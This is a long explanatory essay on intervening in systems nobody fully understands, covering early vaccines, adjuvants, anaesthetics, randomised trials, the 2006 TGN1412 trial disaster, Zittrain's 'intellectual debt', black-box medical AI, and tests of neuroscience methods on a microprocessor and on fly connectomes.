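The immune system is the network of cells and molecules that defends the body against infection. Nobody has equations for it like those meteorologists have for the atmosphere, and doctors can't just watch it as forecasters watch a storm, because their patients need treatment. Vaccination began about a century before anyone discovered viruses, which suggests that doctors can intervene in the immune system beyond what they understand of it. The commenter on LessWrong thought instead that people mostly intervene in it only as far as they understand it.

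### Vaccines before viruses

In the 18th century, people who wanted protection from smallpox had a doctor scratch matter from a smallpox sore into their skin. This usually caused a mild case, though it killed one or two people in a hundred. Edward Jenner, a country doctor in Gloucestershire, had heard that milkmaids who caught cowpox, a much milder disease, didn't get smallpox afterwards. In May 1796 he put matter from a milkmaid's cowpox sore into the arm of an eight-year-old boy, James Phipps. About six weeks later he gave the boy smallpox matter in the usual way, and Phipps stayed well. Others Jenner treated also stayed well, and vaccination spread across Europe within a few years.

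Jenner couldn't have explained this. The leading theory of the time blamed infectious diseases on bad-smelling fumes, as Scherer (2017) points out in *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks*, and germ theory gained little acceptance for another half century. Immunologists now say that the cowpox and smallpox viruses are so alike that immune cells that remember one also recognise the other. Jenner could still test for protection directly, because people knew what smallpox matter normally did to someone who had never had the disease.

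Many other vaccines came from trial and error. *From empirical vaccinology to predictive systems-based vaccine design* (De Lima Coelho and De Lima Coelho, 2026) lists rabies (1885), cholera (1896), diphtheria (1923), tuberculosis (1927) and yellow fever (1935) among them. Louis Pasteur's team made the rabies vaccine from the dried spinal cords of infected rabbits without seeing the microbe. The same approach has worked much less well against HIV and malaria, which change their surfaces or evade the immune system in other ways. The De Lima Coelhos blame this partly on how little immunologists know about the mechanism.

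### Aluminium

Many vaccines contain only a purified piece of a microbe, which often provokes little immune response. Manufacturers therefore add an adjuvant, a substance that strengthens the response. The British immunologist Alexander Glenny reported in 1926 that aluminium salts do this. According to *Novel adjuvants in allergen-specific immunotherapy*, they have since become the most widely used adjuvant in human vaccines, including those for tetanus, whooping cough and hepatitis B.

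In 1989 the American immunologist Charles Janeway called adjuvants the immunologist's "dirty little secret". Textbooks taught that the immune system responds to whatever is foreign, but a pure foreign protein provoked little response unless researchers mixed it with an adjuvant. Janeway suggested that cells also detect signs of microbes. He was right, and this explains why adjuvants made from bacteria work, but not why aluminium salts do, since they contain nothing from a microbe.

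Glenny proposed that the salts work by holding the vaccine in a deposit at the injection site and releasing it slowly. Most researchers accepted this for decades. But *Vaccine adjuvants for infectious disease in the clinic* describes experiments in which researchers removed the deposit as early as two hours after the injection, and the immune response to the vaccine was no weaker. This is strong evidence that slow release is not the main explanation.

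A later candidate is the NLRP3 inflammasome, a cluster of proteins inside certain cells that sets off inflammation. Two research groups found that aluminium adjuvants need it. But according to *Basic Properties and Development Status of Aluminum Adjuvants Used for Vaccines*, mice without NLRP3 had nearly normal responses in another experiment. In 2025, *Adjuvant conditioning shapes the adaptive immune response promoting immunotolerance via NLRP3/interleukin-1* reported weaker responses in such mice, but called the question controversial. *The recent advances in vaccine adjuvants*, also from 2025, describes two other effects. The aluminium salts bind to fats in the outer membrane of dendritic cells, which show pieces of microbes to other immune cells. The salts also clump with the vaccine into particles that dendritic cells readily swallow.

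Several of these mechanisms probably operate together, and their importance may vary with the vaccine. Aluminium salts stimulate antibody production well but are poor at activating the T cells that kill infected cells. Researchers who knew exactly how the salts worked would have a better idea of what to change. The vaccines' safety record is just as informative without that knowledge, because it comes from what happened to the people who received them.

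### Aspirin and ether

Bayer made aspirin in 1897 and began selling it in 1899. In 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body making prostaglandins, which contribute to pain and fever. In 1995 other researchers published the structure of the enzyme that makes prostaglandins, showing where part of the aspirin molecule attaches and blocks it. In *Intellectual Debt*, Zittrain (2022) dates the explanation to 1995, but many pharmacologists would say 1971. Both dates are reasonable, because the 1971 work explains aspirin's effect on the body's chemistry and the 1995 work explains that effect at the level of molecular structure.

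Neither explanation of how aspirin relieves pain revealed a dangerous side effect in children. In the early 1980s, American studies found that children who took aspirin for flu or chickenpox were much more likely to develop Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal disease of the liver and brain. Health officials warned parents, and reported US cases fell from 555 in 1980 to no more than 36 a year after 1987. Researchers still don't know for certain how aspirin contributes to the disease.

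General anaesthesia is harder to explain. William Morton publicly demonstrated ether in Boston in October 1846, and surgeons were using it in London by December. Around 1900, Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton found independently that the more easily an anaesthetic dissolves in oil, the less of it a patient needs. In modern terms,

$$P \times \lambda \approx \text{constant}$$

where $P$ is the pressure of the gas, in atmospheres, at which half of patients don't move when a surgeon cuts them, and $\lambda$ measures how well it dissolves in oil. For nitrous oxide the product is about 1.04 × 1.4, or 1.5, and for halothane it is 0.0075 × 224, or 1.7. One gas is about 140 times as potent as the other, yet the products are nearly equal.

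This rule led people to the mostly mistaken belief that anaesthetics work by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells. Some anaesthetics come in two mirror-image forms that dissolve equally well but differ greatly in strength, which suggests that their shape has to fit a particular site. In 2003 researchers changed a single building block in one receptor protein in mice, and two common injected anaesthetics, propofol and etomidate, largely stopped working on the mice. Researchers now have a good account of the first step in how some of these drugs work, but they still dispute how that step leads to unconsciousness.

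Anaesthetists don't wait for the dispute to end, because they can watch the patient's breathing and blood pressure and adjust the dose every minute. Doctors giving a vaccine can't do this, because they can't remove it once they have injected it.

### What a randomised trial can establish

Suppose that $Y_i(1)$ is what happens to patient $i$ with a treatment, and $Y_i(0)$ is what happens to the same patient without it. Doctors would like to know the average effect on $n$ patients:

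$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)\big]$$

Nobody can observe the same person's outcome both with and without a treatment. But if chance alone decides who gets the treatment, the two groups differ beforehand only by luck, and in a large trial luck makes little difference. The difference between the groups' results is then a good estimate of the treatment's average effect, and doctors can make that estimate without knowing how the treatment works.

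In 1954, American researchers tested Jonas Salk's polio vaccine on about 400,000 children. Of the 200,745 who got the vaccine, 33 developed paralytic polio, compared with 115 of the 201,229 who got a dummy injection. The vaccine prevented about 71 per cent of paralytic cases.

This result was an average. If a drug helps 20 patients in 100 and harms 10, a trial can show a net benefit without showing who should avoid the drug. The result also covers only people like those in the trial, the period the trial lasted, and the product they received. Within weeks of the Salk results, vaccine batches containing live virus from Cutter Laboratories in California paralysed about 200 people and killed ten.

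Trials also miss rare harms. If a harm has probability $p$ for each person, the chance that none of $n$ people suffers it is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

so a trial of 3,000 people in which nobody suffers a certain harm leaves it quite possible that the harm strikes one person in 1,000. In 1999 the maker of RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, withdrew it after it turned out to cause a dangerous folding of the bowel in roughly one baby in 10,000. The makers of the next two such vaccines enrolled more than 60,000 babies in each of their main trials, which showed no increase in the problem. Monitoring after approval later found a few extra cases per 100,000. The mechanism remains unclear, but health authorities know roughly how large the risk is and can weigh it against the deaths that the vaccines prevent.

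### What regulators ask about mechanism

Drug regulators mostly ask for evidence that a drug works, rather than an explanation of how it works. Since 1962, US law has required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, which it defines as evidence from adequate and well-controlled studies. The US Food and Drug Administration requires companies to summarise a drug's mechanism on the label if they know it, and to say that it is unknown if they don't. The label for Provigil, a drug that keeps people awake, states that the way it does so "is unknown". In its guideline for the equivalent document, the European Medicines Agency asks for the mechanism "if known".

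Regulators still consider how a drug works. In draft guidance from 2023, the FDA lets companies support a single good trial with evidence about the drug's mechanism, where it would often expect two trials. International guidelines on biological drugs, such as antibodies, also call for safety tests in animals whose bodies respond to the drug in the relevant way. Knowing how a drug works matters most before the first human dose, when there are no trial results in people. A first-dose trial in London went badly wrong in 2006.

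### Six men at Northwick Park

A T cell is a white blood cell that helps direct the immune response. It normally needs two signals before it acts, one when its receptor recognises a piece of a microbe and another through a surface protein called CD28. TeGenero, a small German company, had an antibody called TGN1412 that bound CD28 so effectively that it could activate T cells almost without the first signal.

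TeGenero had reason to think this would help rather than harm patients whose immune systems were already attacking their own bodies. In rodents, similar antibodies mainly multiplied regulatory T cells, which restrain other immune cells, and relieved diseases resembling rheumatoid arthritis and multiple sclerosis. Monkeys tolerated TGN1412 at high doses. The later review *TGN1412* notes that the monkeys did release low levels of cytokines, the chemical messengers of inflammation, and argues that this should have prompted more caution.

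TeGenero based the first human dose on the amount that had done the monkeys no visible harm, 50 mg per kilogram of body weight. The company used a standard conversion for body size to get 16 mg per kilogram for a person, then divided by 160 to get 0.1 mg per kilogram. Sims gives this arithmetic in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*.

Sims, who worked in the drug industry, then calculates how much of the target this dose would occupy. If $C$ is the drug's concentration in the blood, and $K$ is the concentration at which it occupies half its targets, the occupied share is roughly

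$$\frac{C}{C + K} = \frac{18.7}{18.7 + 1.88} \approx 0.91$$

with both figures in billionths of a mole per litre. The supposedly cautious first dose would have occupied about nine-tenths of the CD28 it could reach. That can be reasonable for a drug that blocks its target, but TGN1412 switched its target on. Starting with less than a tenth occupied would have meant a dose of about 0.001 mg per kilogram, a hundred times lower. Sims did this sum with hindsight, though it doesn't depend on knowing what went wrong.

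The trial took place on 13 March 2006 in a private unit at Northwick Park Hospital. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), who treated the men in intensive care, describe it in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*. Eight healthy men had infusions ten minutes apart, six of TGN1412 and two of salt water. The first headaches began 50 minutes after infusion, when the staff had already dosed nearly everyone. Backache, vomiting, diarrhoea and fever followed. The median level of the inflammatory cytokine TNF-α rose from 2.8 to 1,760 picograms per millilitre within an hour, and to nearly 4,700 by four hours. The staff didn't have these results at the time because the plan was to send blood to an outside laboratory eight hours after the infusion.

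After 12 hours, one man could barely get enough oxygen even when breathing it pure, so doctors put him on a ventilator. The other five went to intensive care four hours later. All six had failing kidneys, fluid in the lungs and blood that didn't clot properly, and their lymphocytes (the white cells that include T cells) had almost disappeared from the blood. The doctors gave them steroids and filtered their blood by machine. Four improved within a few days. The other two were much sicker, and one spent 21 days in intensive care, with dead tissue on his fingers and all his toes. All six survived, some with permanent injuries.

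### Why the monkeys were fine

Regulators tested the same batch and found no contamination or dosing error. The part of CD28 that the antibody binds is identical in humans and monkeys, which rules out some researchers' suspicion that a slightly different shape made the antibody bind less firmly to monkey CD28. Waibler, Sender and colleagues (2008), in *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies*, showed that the difference was in how the cells responded. TGN1412 caused a long-lasting rise in calcium, an early step in activation, inside human T cells but not monkey T cells.

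According to *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia*, researchers first proposed a probable mechanism in 2010. After an infection, some T cells remain in the tissues as effector memory cells, ready to release cytokines if the microbe returns. In people, many of these cells carry CD28, so TGN1412 activated them all at once. *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* explains that the corresponding cells in the monkeys lack CD28. Laboratory rodents, which live in clean cages, have few such memory cells, and their regulatory T cells quickly suppressed any response.

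This explanation may be incomplete. *Living in LALA land?* argues that researchers underestimated the role of the antibody's other end, which can attach to receptors on other cells. Some researchers also think monocytes, a different kind of white blood cell, helped start the reaction.

### Would knowing more have prevented it?

Anyone who knew about the memory cells would have stopped TeGenero's trial, so more knowledge of the right kind would have prevented the harm. But TeGenero already had a mechanistic argument for the drug. The argument was easy to follow and true of rats, and it made the drug look safer than it was.

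The account had a visible gap. CD28 is on most T cells, so it's odd that an antibody against CD28 should mainly affect the regulatory ones. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) suggests that the failure to explore this surprising selectivity may be the root cause of what happened. That seems right to me as a criticism of the science, though nobody can say whether exploring the selectivity would have led researchers to the memory cells in time.

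There were also ways to limit the harm without explaining the reaction. Someone at TeGenero had told the ethics committee that a cytokine reaction was possible but that the risk was low. With that warning, the staff could have given the drug to one man and waited a day before treating the others, and five of the six would have come to no harm. A better test on human cells would have helped too. Science Business' *Action needed from industry in wake of disastrous drug trial* reports that a British government laboratory reproduced the reaction in human cells within six months, although nobody had yet explained it. The laboratory did this by fixing the antibody to a surface instead of leaving it loose in the liquid.

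An official inquiry under Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, concluded that the animal and laboratory tests had met the requirements but hadn't predicted a safe dose. The most obvious of its 22 recommendations, described in Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials*, was to give the first dose of such a drug to one person and wait before dosing anyone else. The Royal Statistical Society wanted companies to justify the waiting time and to keep healthy volunteers out of high-risk trials. In 2007 the European Medicines Agency told companies to consider the lowest dose likely to have any effect, as Sims does, as well as the highest dose that seems safe.

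Researchers later tested the antibody again under a new name. In a trial published in 2014, healthy volunteers took doses starting at a thousandth of the London dose and showed signs of regulatory T cell activity without a cytokine storm. Even under the new rules, a different kind of drug killed a volunteer in Rennes, France, in 2016 after several daily doses, although similar drugs from other companies had seemed safe. European regulators tightened their guidance again the following year.

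### Predicting who will respond to a vaccine

Vaccines work better in some people than in others, and doctors usually have to measure antibodies weeks later to find out who has responded. In 2009 Troy Querec and colleagues tried to predict the response to the yellow fever vaccine from blood taken in the first week. They measured the activity of thousands of genes in one group of volunteers, looked for combinations associated with a strong response later, and tested these on a second group. *Deciphering Immune Responses to Immunization via Transcriptional Analysis* reports an accuracy of up to 90 per cent and names two of the genes, *EIF2AK4* and *TNFRSF17*. The groups were small, with only ten people in the second, so the percentage is rather uncertain.

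A signature like this could predict the response to a vaccine without causing it. Researchers have to intervene to find out whether its genes play a causal role. Some of the same team later bred mice whose dendritic cells lacked the first of these genes, which helps cells cope with stress, and the mice had a weaker T cell response to the vaccine. In that case, the prediction led researchers to part of a mechanism.

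Since then, researchers have found many more signatures, some present before the injection. Santos-Peral, Zaucha and colleagues (2025), in *Basal T cell activation predicts yellow fever vaccine response*, report that the activity of a person's T cells before vaccination predicts their response to the yellow fever vaccine, which Querec also studied. *An innate immune signature induced by AS01- or AS03-adjuvanted vaccines* (2024) describes an early signature that predicted peak antibody levels, levels about a year later, and levels after a further dose. This signature still needs to be confirmed in other studies.

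The main difficulty is that a signature may not carry over to other people or other vaccines. A set of genes that predicted a strong response to flu vaccine in young adults tended to predict a weaker one in older adults. De Lima Coelho and De Lima Coelho warn about this and about models that fit the quirks of a small group. As of 2026, this work helps researchers compare and design vaccines more than it helps doctors decide whom to vaccinate.

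### Borrowing against an explanation

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, calls the use of answers that nobody can yet explain "intellectual debt". He thinks it would be pedantic to refuse a life-saving drug because its mechanism is unknown. But he worries that the debt builds up unnoticed, and that machine learning is now spreading the use of unexplained answers from drug discovery to many other fields.

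Zittrain gives three reasons to worry about relying on unexplained answers. First, without a theory, it's hard to tell how something will behave in unusual conditions. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that people saw no change, and an image recognition program classified it as guacamole. Second, unexplained systems can affect each other. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon were setting prices automatically. One charged 0.9983 times the other's price, and the other charged 1.27059 times the first's. Each round multiplied the price by about 1.27, and a used book about flies passed a million dollars. Third, if companies are satisfied with answers alone, fewer people may do the research that explains them. Zittrain wants a public record of where society relies on unexplained answers, and he wants academics to be able to examine the systems involved.

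The point about interactions is the strongest one for medicine. A thousand drugs make 499,500 pairs, too many to run a trial of each. Pharmacologists can still predict many interactions, partly because they know some of the mechanism. A small number of liver enzymes break down most drugs, so a company can test a new drug against those enzymes instead of testing it with every other drug. This requires much less than a full account of how the drug works.

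One reply to Zittrain is that his debt metaphor assumes someone can eventually find the missing explanation. Gyges suspects that some neural networks may have no explanation shorter than themselves, which would make the debt permanent. Another reply is that explanations can be risky too, if people act on them before testing them. The philosopher Alex John London holds a similar view.

London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black‐Box Medical Decisions* that medicine is right to rank tested accuracy above explanation. Doctors lack the nearly complete knowledge of causes that lets engineers explain why a bridge will stand, so doctors' theories are often less reliable than their trial results. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the breast and much of the surrounding tissue, on the theory that taking more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually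 showed the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them, got more cancer than those who took neither. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, though nearly all of them presumably had a plausible rationale.

London concludes that preferring a less accurate medical program merely because people can follow it is "a lethal prejudice". But he doesn't think accuracy in one task justifies using a program for another. In a well-known case, a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, so fewer of them died. London says the network correctly predicted what happens under normal care, but that it would be a mistake to use it to decide who needs care.

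This is a good answer, but the case also supports the other side. The researchers noticed the problem because a simpler model, trained on the same records, contained a rule about asthma that they could read. Without it, they might not have known which question to ask. Joshua Hatherley, Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard add that a program benefits patients only through what doctors do with its output, so a slightly less accurate one that doctors interpret correctly may save more lives. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, finds a compelling case against unexplained programs that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

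London's argument is most convincing where good trials already exist. It helps less with a first dose, because someone has to choose that dose before there are any human results to rank above the theory. At Northwick Park, researchers had a theory about regulatory T cells and results from monkeys that had stayed healthy on the drug. The best protection would have been to act as though both might be wrong.

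## Would a complete record of a brain explain how it works?

TeGenero's researchers were missing a fact about human memory cells, but even having all the facts about the immune system might not be enough to understand it. Neuroscientists can now test whether having all the facts is enough to understand a brain, because they have mapped every neuron (nerve cell) in the brain of a fruit fly. Before that map existed, two neuroscientists tested the idea on a machine that engineers already understood.

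They took the idea from a broken radio. Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, imagined how his fellow cell biologists would repair an old transistor radio with about a hundred components. They would get hold of many identical working radios and sort the parts by shape and colour. Then they would remove parts one at a time, or shoot at the radios with metal particles, and see which damage stopped the music. One researcher would find that a radio goes silent without a long extendable rod, and would name the rod the Most Important Component. A rival would find radios that play without the rod but need a piece of graphite. Eventually someone would discover a switch that decides which of the two a radio needs. (The rod and the graphite are presumably aerials for different wavebands.)

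All this might let the biologists replace a burnt-out part, but it wouldn't help with a radio whose parts look fine but are out of tune. Lazebnik thought engineers do better than biologists because they share a language of circuit diagrams, which gives the properties of each component in numbers and lets them recognise an amplifier in a device they have never seen. His own radio stayed broken partly because he had lost its diagram. He wanted biologists to have a language like the engineers'.

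### The Donkey Kong transistors

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) carried out a similar investigation with real data. It studied the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. An early Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Hobbyists had dissolved the casing of several of these chips in acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 transistors, or tiny electrical switches, are connected. From the wiring, they built a simulation that gives the state of every transistor at every moment and runs the original games.

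Engineers understand this chip completely. It reads an instruction from memory, such as an order to add two numbers. One group of transistors decodes the instruction and turns on the circuits needed to carry it out, another does the addition, and a third stores the result. Then the chip reads the next instruction. The adding circuit is made of smaller circuits that each add two binary digits, and these are made of logic gates with a few transistors each. This explanation, which students learn at university, contains very little about individual transistors.

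Jonas and Kording treated the chip as an animal with three behaviours: loading Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They simulated ten seconds of each game and applied standard neuroscience methods to see whether these would produce anything like the engineers' account.

Neurologists have long learned about the brain from lesions, meaning damage to one part of it. Jonas and Kording damaged each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether the chip still drew the first picture of each game. They found 1,565 transistors whose loss made no difference, 1,560 whose loss stopped all three games, 200 whose loss stopped two, and 186 whose loss stopped only one. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) By the usual reasoning about lesions, some of those 186 transistors are specifically responsible for Donkey Kong.

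An engineer would call this finding misleading, because no transistor on the chip is specific to Donkey Kong. Suppose a damaged transistor stops the chip from carrying when it adds. In binary, 5 + 2 is 101 + 010, which needs no carrying, but 5 + 3 is 101 + 011, which does. A game that only has to compute 5 + 2 while loading will still load, but one that has to compute 5 + 3 may not, even though the transistor has the same function in both games.

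The lesion results would be more useful to someone who only wanted to know which transistors they could damage without stopping these three games from loading. The results meet the safe-intervention standard for that one purpose, but they don't show what the same damage would do to a fourth game, or to a later level of these three.

Neuroscientists also look for tuning. A neuron in the visual part of the brain may fire most when an animal sees a line at a certain angle, and researchers often conclude that the neuron helps to detect such lines. Jonas and Kording counted how often each transistor switched on and compared this with the brightness of the most recent dot on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five they show has any direct role in setting the brightness of a dot. The tuning probably arises because the chip does different work at different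 stages of a game, and the screen is brighter at some stages than at others.

The correlations among transistors looked equally promising. Most pairs in a sample of 64 hardly varied together, yet the group switched in a far more coordinated way than 64 independent transistors would. Researchers have found the same pattern in living neurons and hoped to learn from it how neurons interact. Average activity over small regions of the chip also rose and fell in rhythms resembling brain waves. The chip's rhythms are by-products of the calculation, and an engineer can learn almost nothing from their particular frequencies about how information moves.

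Another common method, Granger causality, tests whether the past activity of region $X$ improves a forecast of region $Y$ that already uses $Y$'s own past. If it does, researchers draw an arrow from $X$ to $Y$. But $X$ can pass this test without influencing $Y$, just as a barometer helps forecast storms without causing them. Some of Jonas and Kording's arrows were right, including one from the registers, which hold numbers the chip is working on, to the accumulator, which collects results. Other arrows were wrong, and some were missing. In Pitfall, the analysis showed no influence of the accumulator on the registers, although there certainly is one.

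Finally, Jonas and Kording used a program to summarise the activity of all the transistors as a mixture of six patterns. Two of the patterns closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. The method found these real features of the chip without help, but Jonas and Kording recognised them only because they could compare the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. Someone who knew only these features would not know that the chip follows a list of instructions.

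A complete record, with no missing measurements or noise, didn't lead to an explanation. It allowed perfect predictions, but only for someone who ran the simulation.

### Is a chip a fair test?

When Jonas presented this work at a workshop before publication, some neuroscientists were delighted and others said he was attacking a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute, quoted in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains have spare circuits that take over when others fail, they vary from one occasion to the next, and they rewire themselves whenever an animal learns. Brains also evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip to exact specifications, and Sejnowski doesn't expect methods that suit one to suit the other.

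Some of these differences strengthen Jonas and Kording's argument. Lesions are harder to interpret in a brain than in a chip because brains have spare circuits and vary randomly. The chip should have been easier to analyze, since it has only one kind of transistor and behaves identically every time.

Sejnowski's point about learning is more damaging. The games came on cartridges, so nothing in the chip's wiring is specific to any one game, and the lesion study could not have found a Donkey Kong transistor. In a brain, as Sejnowski put it, the software is the hardware. What an animal has learned is at least partly in its connections, so a lesion might remove something specific to one behaviour. The lesion study's failure is therefore weaker evidence about brains than the failure of the tuning and correlation studies, which doesn't depend on where the program is stored.

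Better experiments would probably have revealed more, as Jonas and Kording accept. If they had made the chip repeat a single addition, damage that spoiled the answer would have pointed to the adding circuit. But you would only design that experiment if you already suspected that the chip adds, and neuroscientists can rarely get an animal to perform just one step of a calculation.

Another improvement is to damage several parts at once. Suppose that either of two neurons can do a job alone, and that the system scores 100 if at least one of them works and 0 if neither does. Removing one at a time has no effect, so both look useless. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, dealt with this by using the Shapley value, which economists invented for sharing out the proceeds of joint work. Imagine adding the parts to an empty system one by one, in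 every possible order. The value of part $i$ is its average contribution at the moment when it joins:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of parts, $S$ is the set of parts already in place, and $v$ is the score. In the example, the first neuron added raises the score by 100 and the second doesn't change it, so each neuron gets a value of 50.

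Fakhar and Hilgetag applied this method to a tiny artificial network that played Space Invaders. It played badly, averaging 337 points, compared with 1,652 for people and 148 for random moves. When they silenced one unit at a time, unit 0 seemed hardly to matter. Yet cutting the connection from unit 0 back to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. They then estimated Shapley values from a sample of 1,000 orders, which ranked unit 0 first and linked its importance to that loop. Silencing units one at a time had therefore been misleading even in a network this small. But Shapley values only rank the parts, so Fakhar and Hilgetag had to look at what the important units were doing to find that these units worked by inhibiting themselves and each other.

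In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) thinks artificial networks are a fairer test of neuroscience's methods than a chip, because their units work a little like neurons and they learn their connections. Lindsay also counts it as an advantage that nobody knows in advance how a trained network works, since researchers who already know the answer may think a method led them to it when their own knowledge guided them. Lindsay proposes that researchers use the method to form a hypothesis about the network, then test the hypothesis with a new experiment. Experiments on artificial networks have already shown that units strongly tuned to one kind of image can matter less to a network's performance than neuroscientists would expect, and that strong tuning sometimes goes with worse performance.

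### What the wiring diagrams have delivered

The first animal with a complete wiring diagram was *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. John White and colleagues published the diagram of its 302 neurons in 1986. By then, Martin Chalfie and colleagues had used the diagram, and had killed chosen cells in living worms with a laser, to work out how a light touch on the head makes the worm back away and a touch on the tail makes it move forward. They could follow the signal from the touch-sensitive cells, through a few intermediate neurons, to the neurons that drive the muscles. This is the kind of mechanistic explanation that Machamer and colleagues describe.

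The rest of the worm has been much harder to understand. In 2023, Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues at Princeton stimulated neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't travel as expected from the wiring. One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they aren't connected to, which a wiring diagram doesn't show.

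A fruit fly's brain is several hundred times larger. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps one female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses (junctions between neurons). A program traced the neurons through electron microscope images, and scientists and volunteers corrected its mistakes.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned this map into a working model with remarkably few assumptions. Every model neuron has a voltage. When neuron $i$ fires, the voltage of each neuron $j$ that it connects to changes by roughly

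$$\Delta v_j = \pm\, W n_{ij}$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from $i$ to $j$. The sign depends on whether $i$ excites or inhibits, which another program had guessed from the images. The voltage leaks away with time, but if it reaches a threshold first, neuron $j$ fires too. $W$ is the same for every synapse in the brain, and it was the only number that the team had to choose for themselves.

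The team tested the model on feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, a sort of folding snout, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired in every simulation. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one of 100 simulations.

Next they used the model to predict the effect of switching on each of 106 types of neuron, and tested the predictions in real flies engineered so that red light would activate the chosen type. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly lift its proboscis, and 10 of them did. Four of the 95 types predicted to have no effect also made the fly lift it. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, but always predicting "no effect" would have been right about 92. The 10 correct predictions out of 11 are stronger evidence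 for the model, because that result would be very unlikely by luck when only 14 of the 106 types had any effect.

The model's failures are also informative. Activating a neuron type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but has no such effect in the model. Phantom inhibits a second type of neuron, which inhibits a third, which drives MN9. In a real fly, the second type may well be active all the time, so inhibiting it lets the third drive MN9. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting the second type has no effect. Shiu and colleagues offer this explanation as a guess, but it is a specific, testable answer to Byrnes's question, "why did it do that?"

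This result looks much better than Jonas and Kording's, though both teams began with a wiring diagram and a simulation. The main difference is that Shiu and colleagues already knew which neurons taste sugar and which one lifts the proboscis, so they could ask how a signal gets from one to the other. Their answer involves a few dozen cell types out of a whole brain. They had no similar starting point for other questions, such as how a fly decides to stop walking.

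Newer work also starts from a known input and a known movement. In *A comprehensive mechanosensory connectome reveals a somatotopically organized neural circuit architecture*, Calle-Schuler, Santana-Cruz and colleagues (2026) traced the connections of the touch-sensitive bristles on a fly's head and found circuits arranged by bristle position. This arrangement would help explain how a fly aims its legs at the spot where it feels dust.

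It is also unclear which details in a map of one fly's brain matter. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compared the map with an earlier one of part of another fly's brain. Connections of more than ten synapses were nearly always present in both, but their strengths varied surprisingly, even between the two sides of one brain. Work from Eve Marder's laboratory in 2004 suggests a possible reason. The laboratory simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-neuron circuit that drives part of a lobster's stomach. About 2 per cent produced a realistic rhythm, including circuits with very different connection strengths. Exact measurements of one lobster's circuit would therefore include many details that don't affect the rhythm, and the measurements alone wouldn't show which ones those are.

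A complete map of a mammal's brain is still far off. In 1979 Francis Crick said it was no use asking for things like the wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain together with the firing of all its neurons. In 2025 MICrONS, a large American collaboration, came close. It recorded about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex of a mouse watching videos, then mapped the same cubic millimetre, which contained more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. One team confirmed that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect to each other. Another trained an artificial network on recordings from several mice, and the network accurately predicted how neurons would respond to new kinds of video. Lindsay mentions the standard complaint that such models replace one black box with another.

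### Understanding the recipe instead

Kording later suggested that neuroscientists may be looking for the wrong kind of explanation. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, note that a network which recognises objects in photographs takes fewer than 100 lines of code to define and train. Students can learn what every line does, but nobody can explain how the trained weights let it distinguish a cat from a dog. So, at least for now, the best way to understand the network is through its architecture (how its units are arranged), its objective (what training rewards) and its learning rule (how each error changes the weights). They propose that neuroscientists should likewise ask how the brain learns to work rather than how it works.

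Their argument depends on whether a system can be compressed into a few rules. There are 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, but three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Nobody has found such a short set of rules for Go, despite centuries of instruction books, and each added rule still leaves a lot for further rules to improve. Recognising objects is probably like Go, because the world is full of facts that don't follow from other facts. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often carry them. No principle would let you work this out, so a system that knows such things has to store them. In 2019, researchers couldn't easily shrink a good photograph-recognising network below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the shrunken networks were no easier to interpret.

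The genetic instructions for building a brain, by contrast, have to be fairly short. Human DNA can hold at most about 6 billion bits, less than a gigabyte, and much of it is repetitive or unrelated to the brain. An adult brain has about 100 trillion synapses, so DNA can't specify them one by one.

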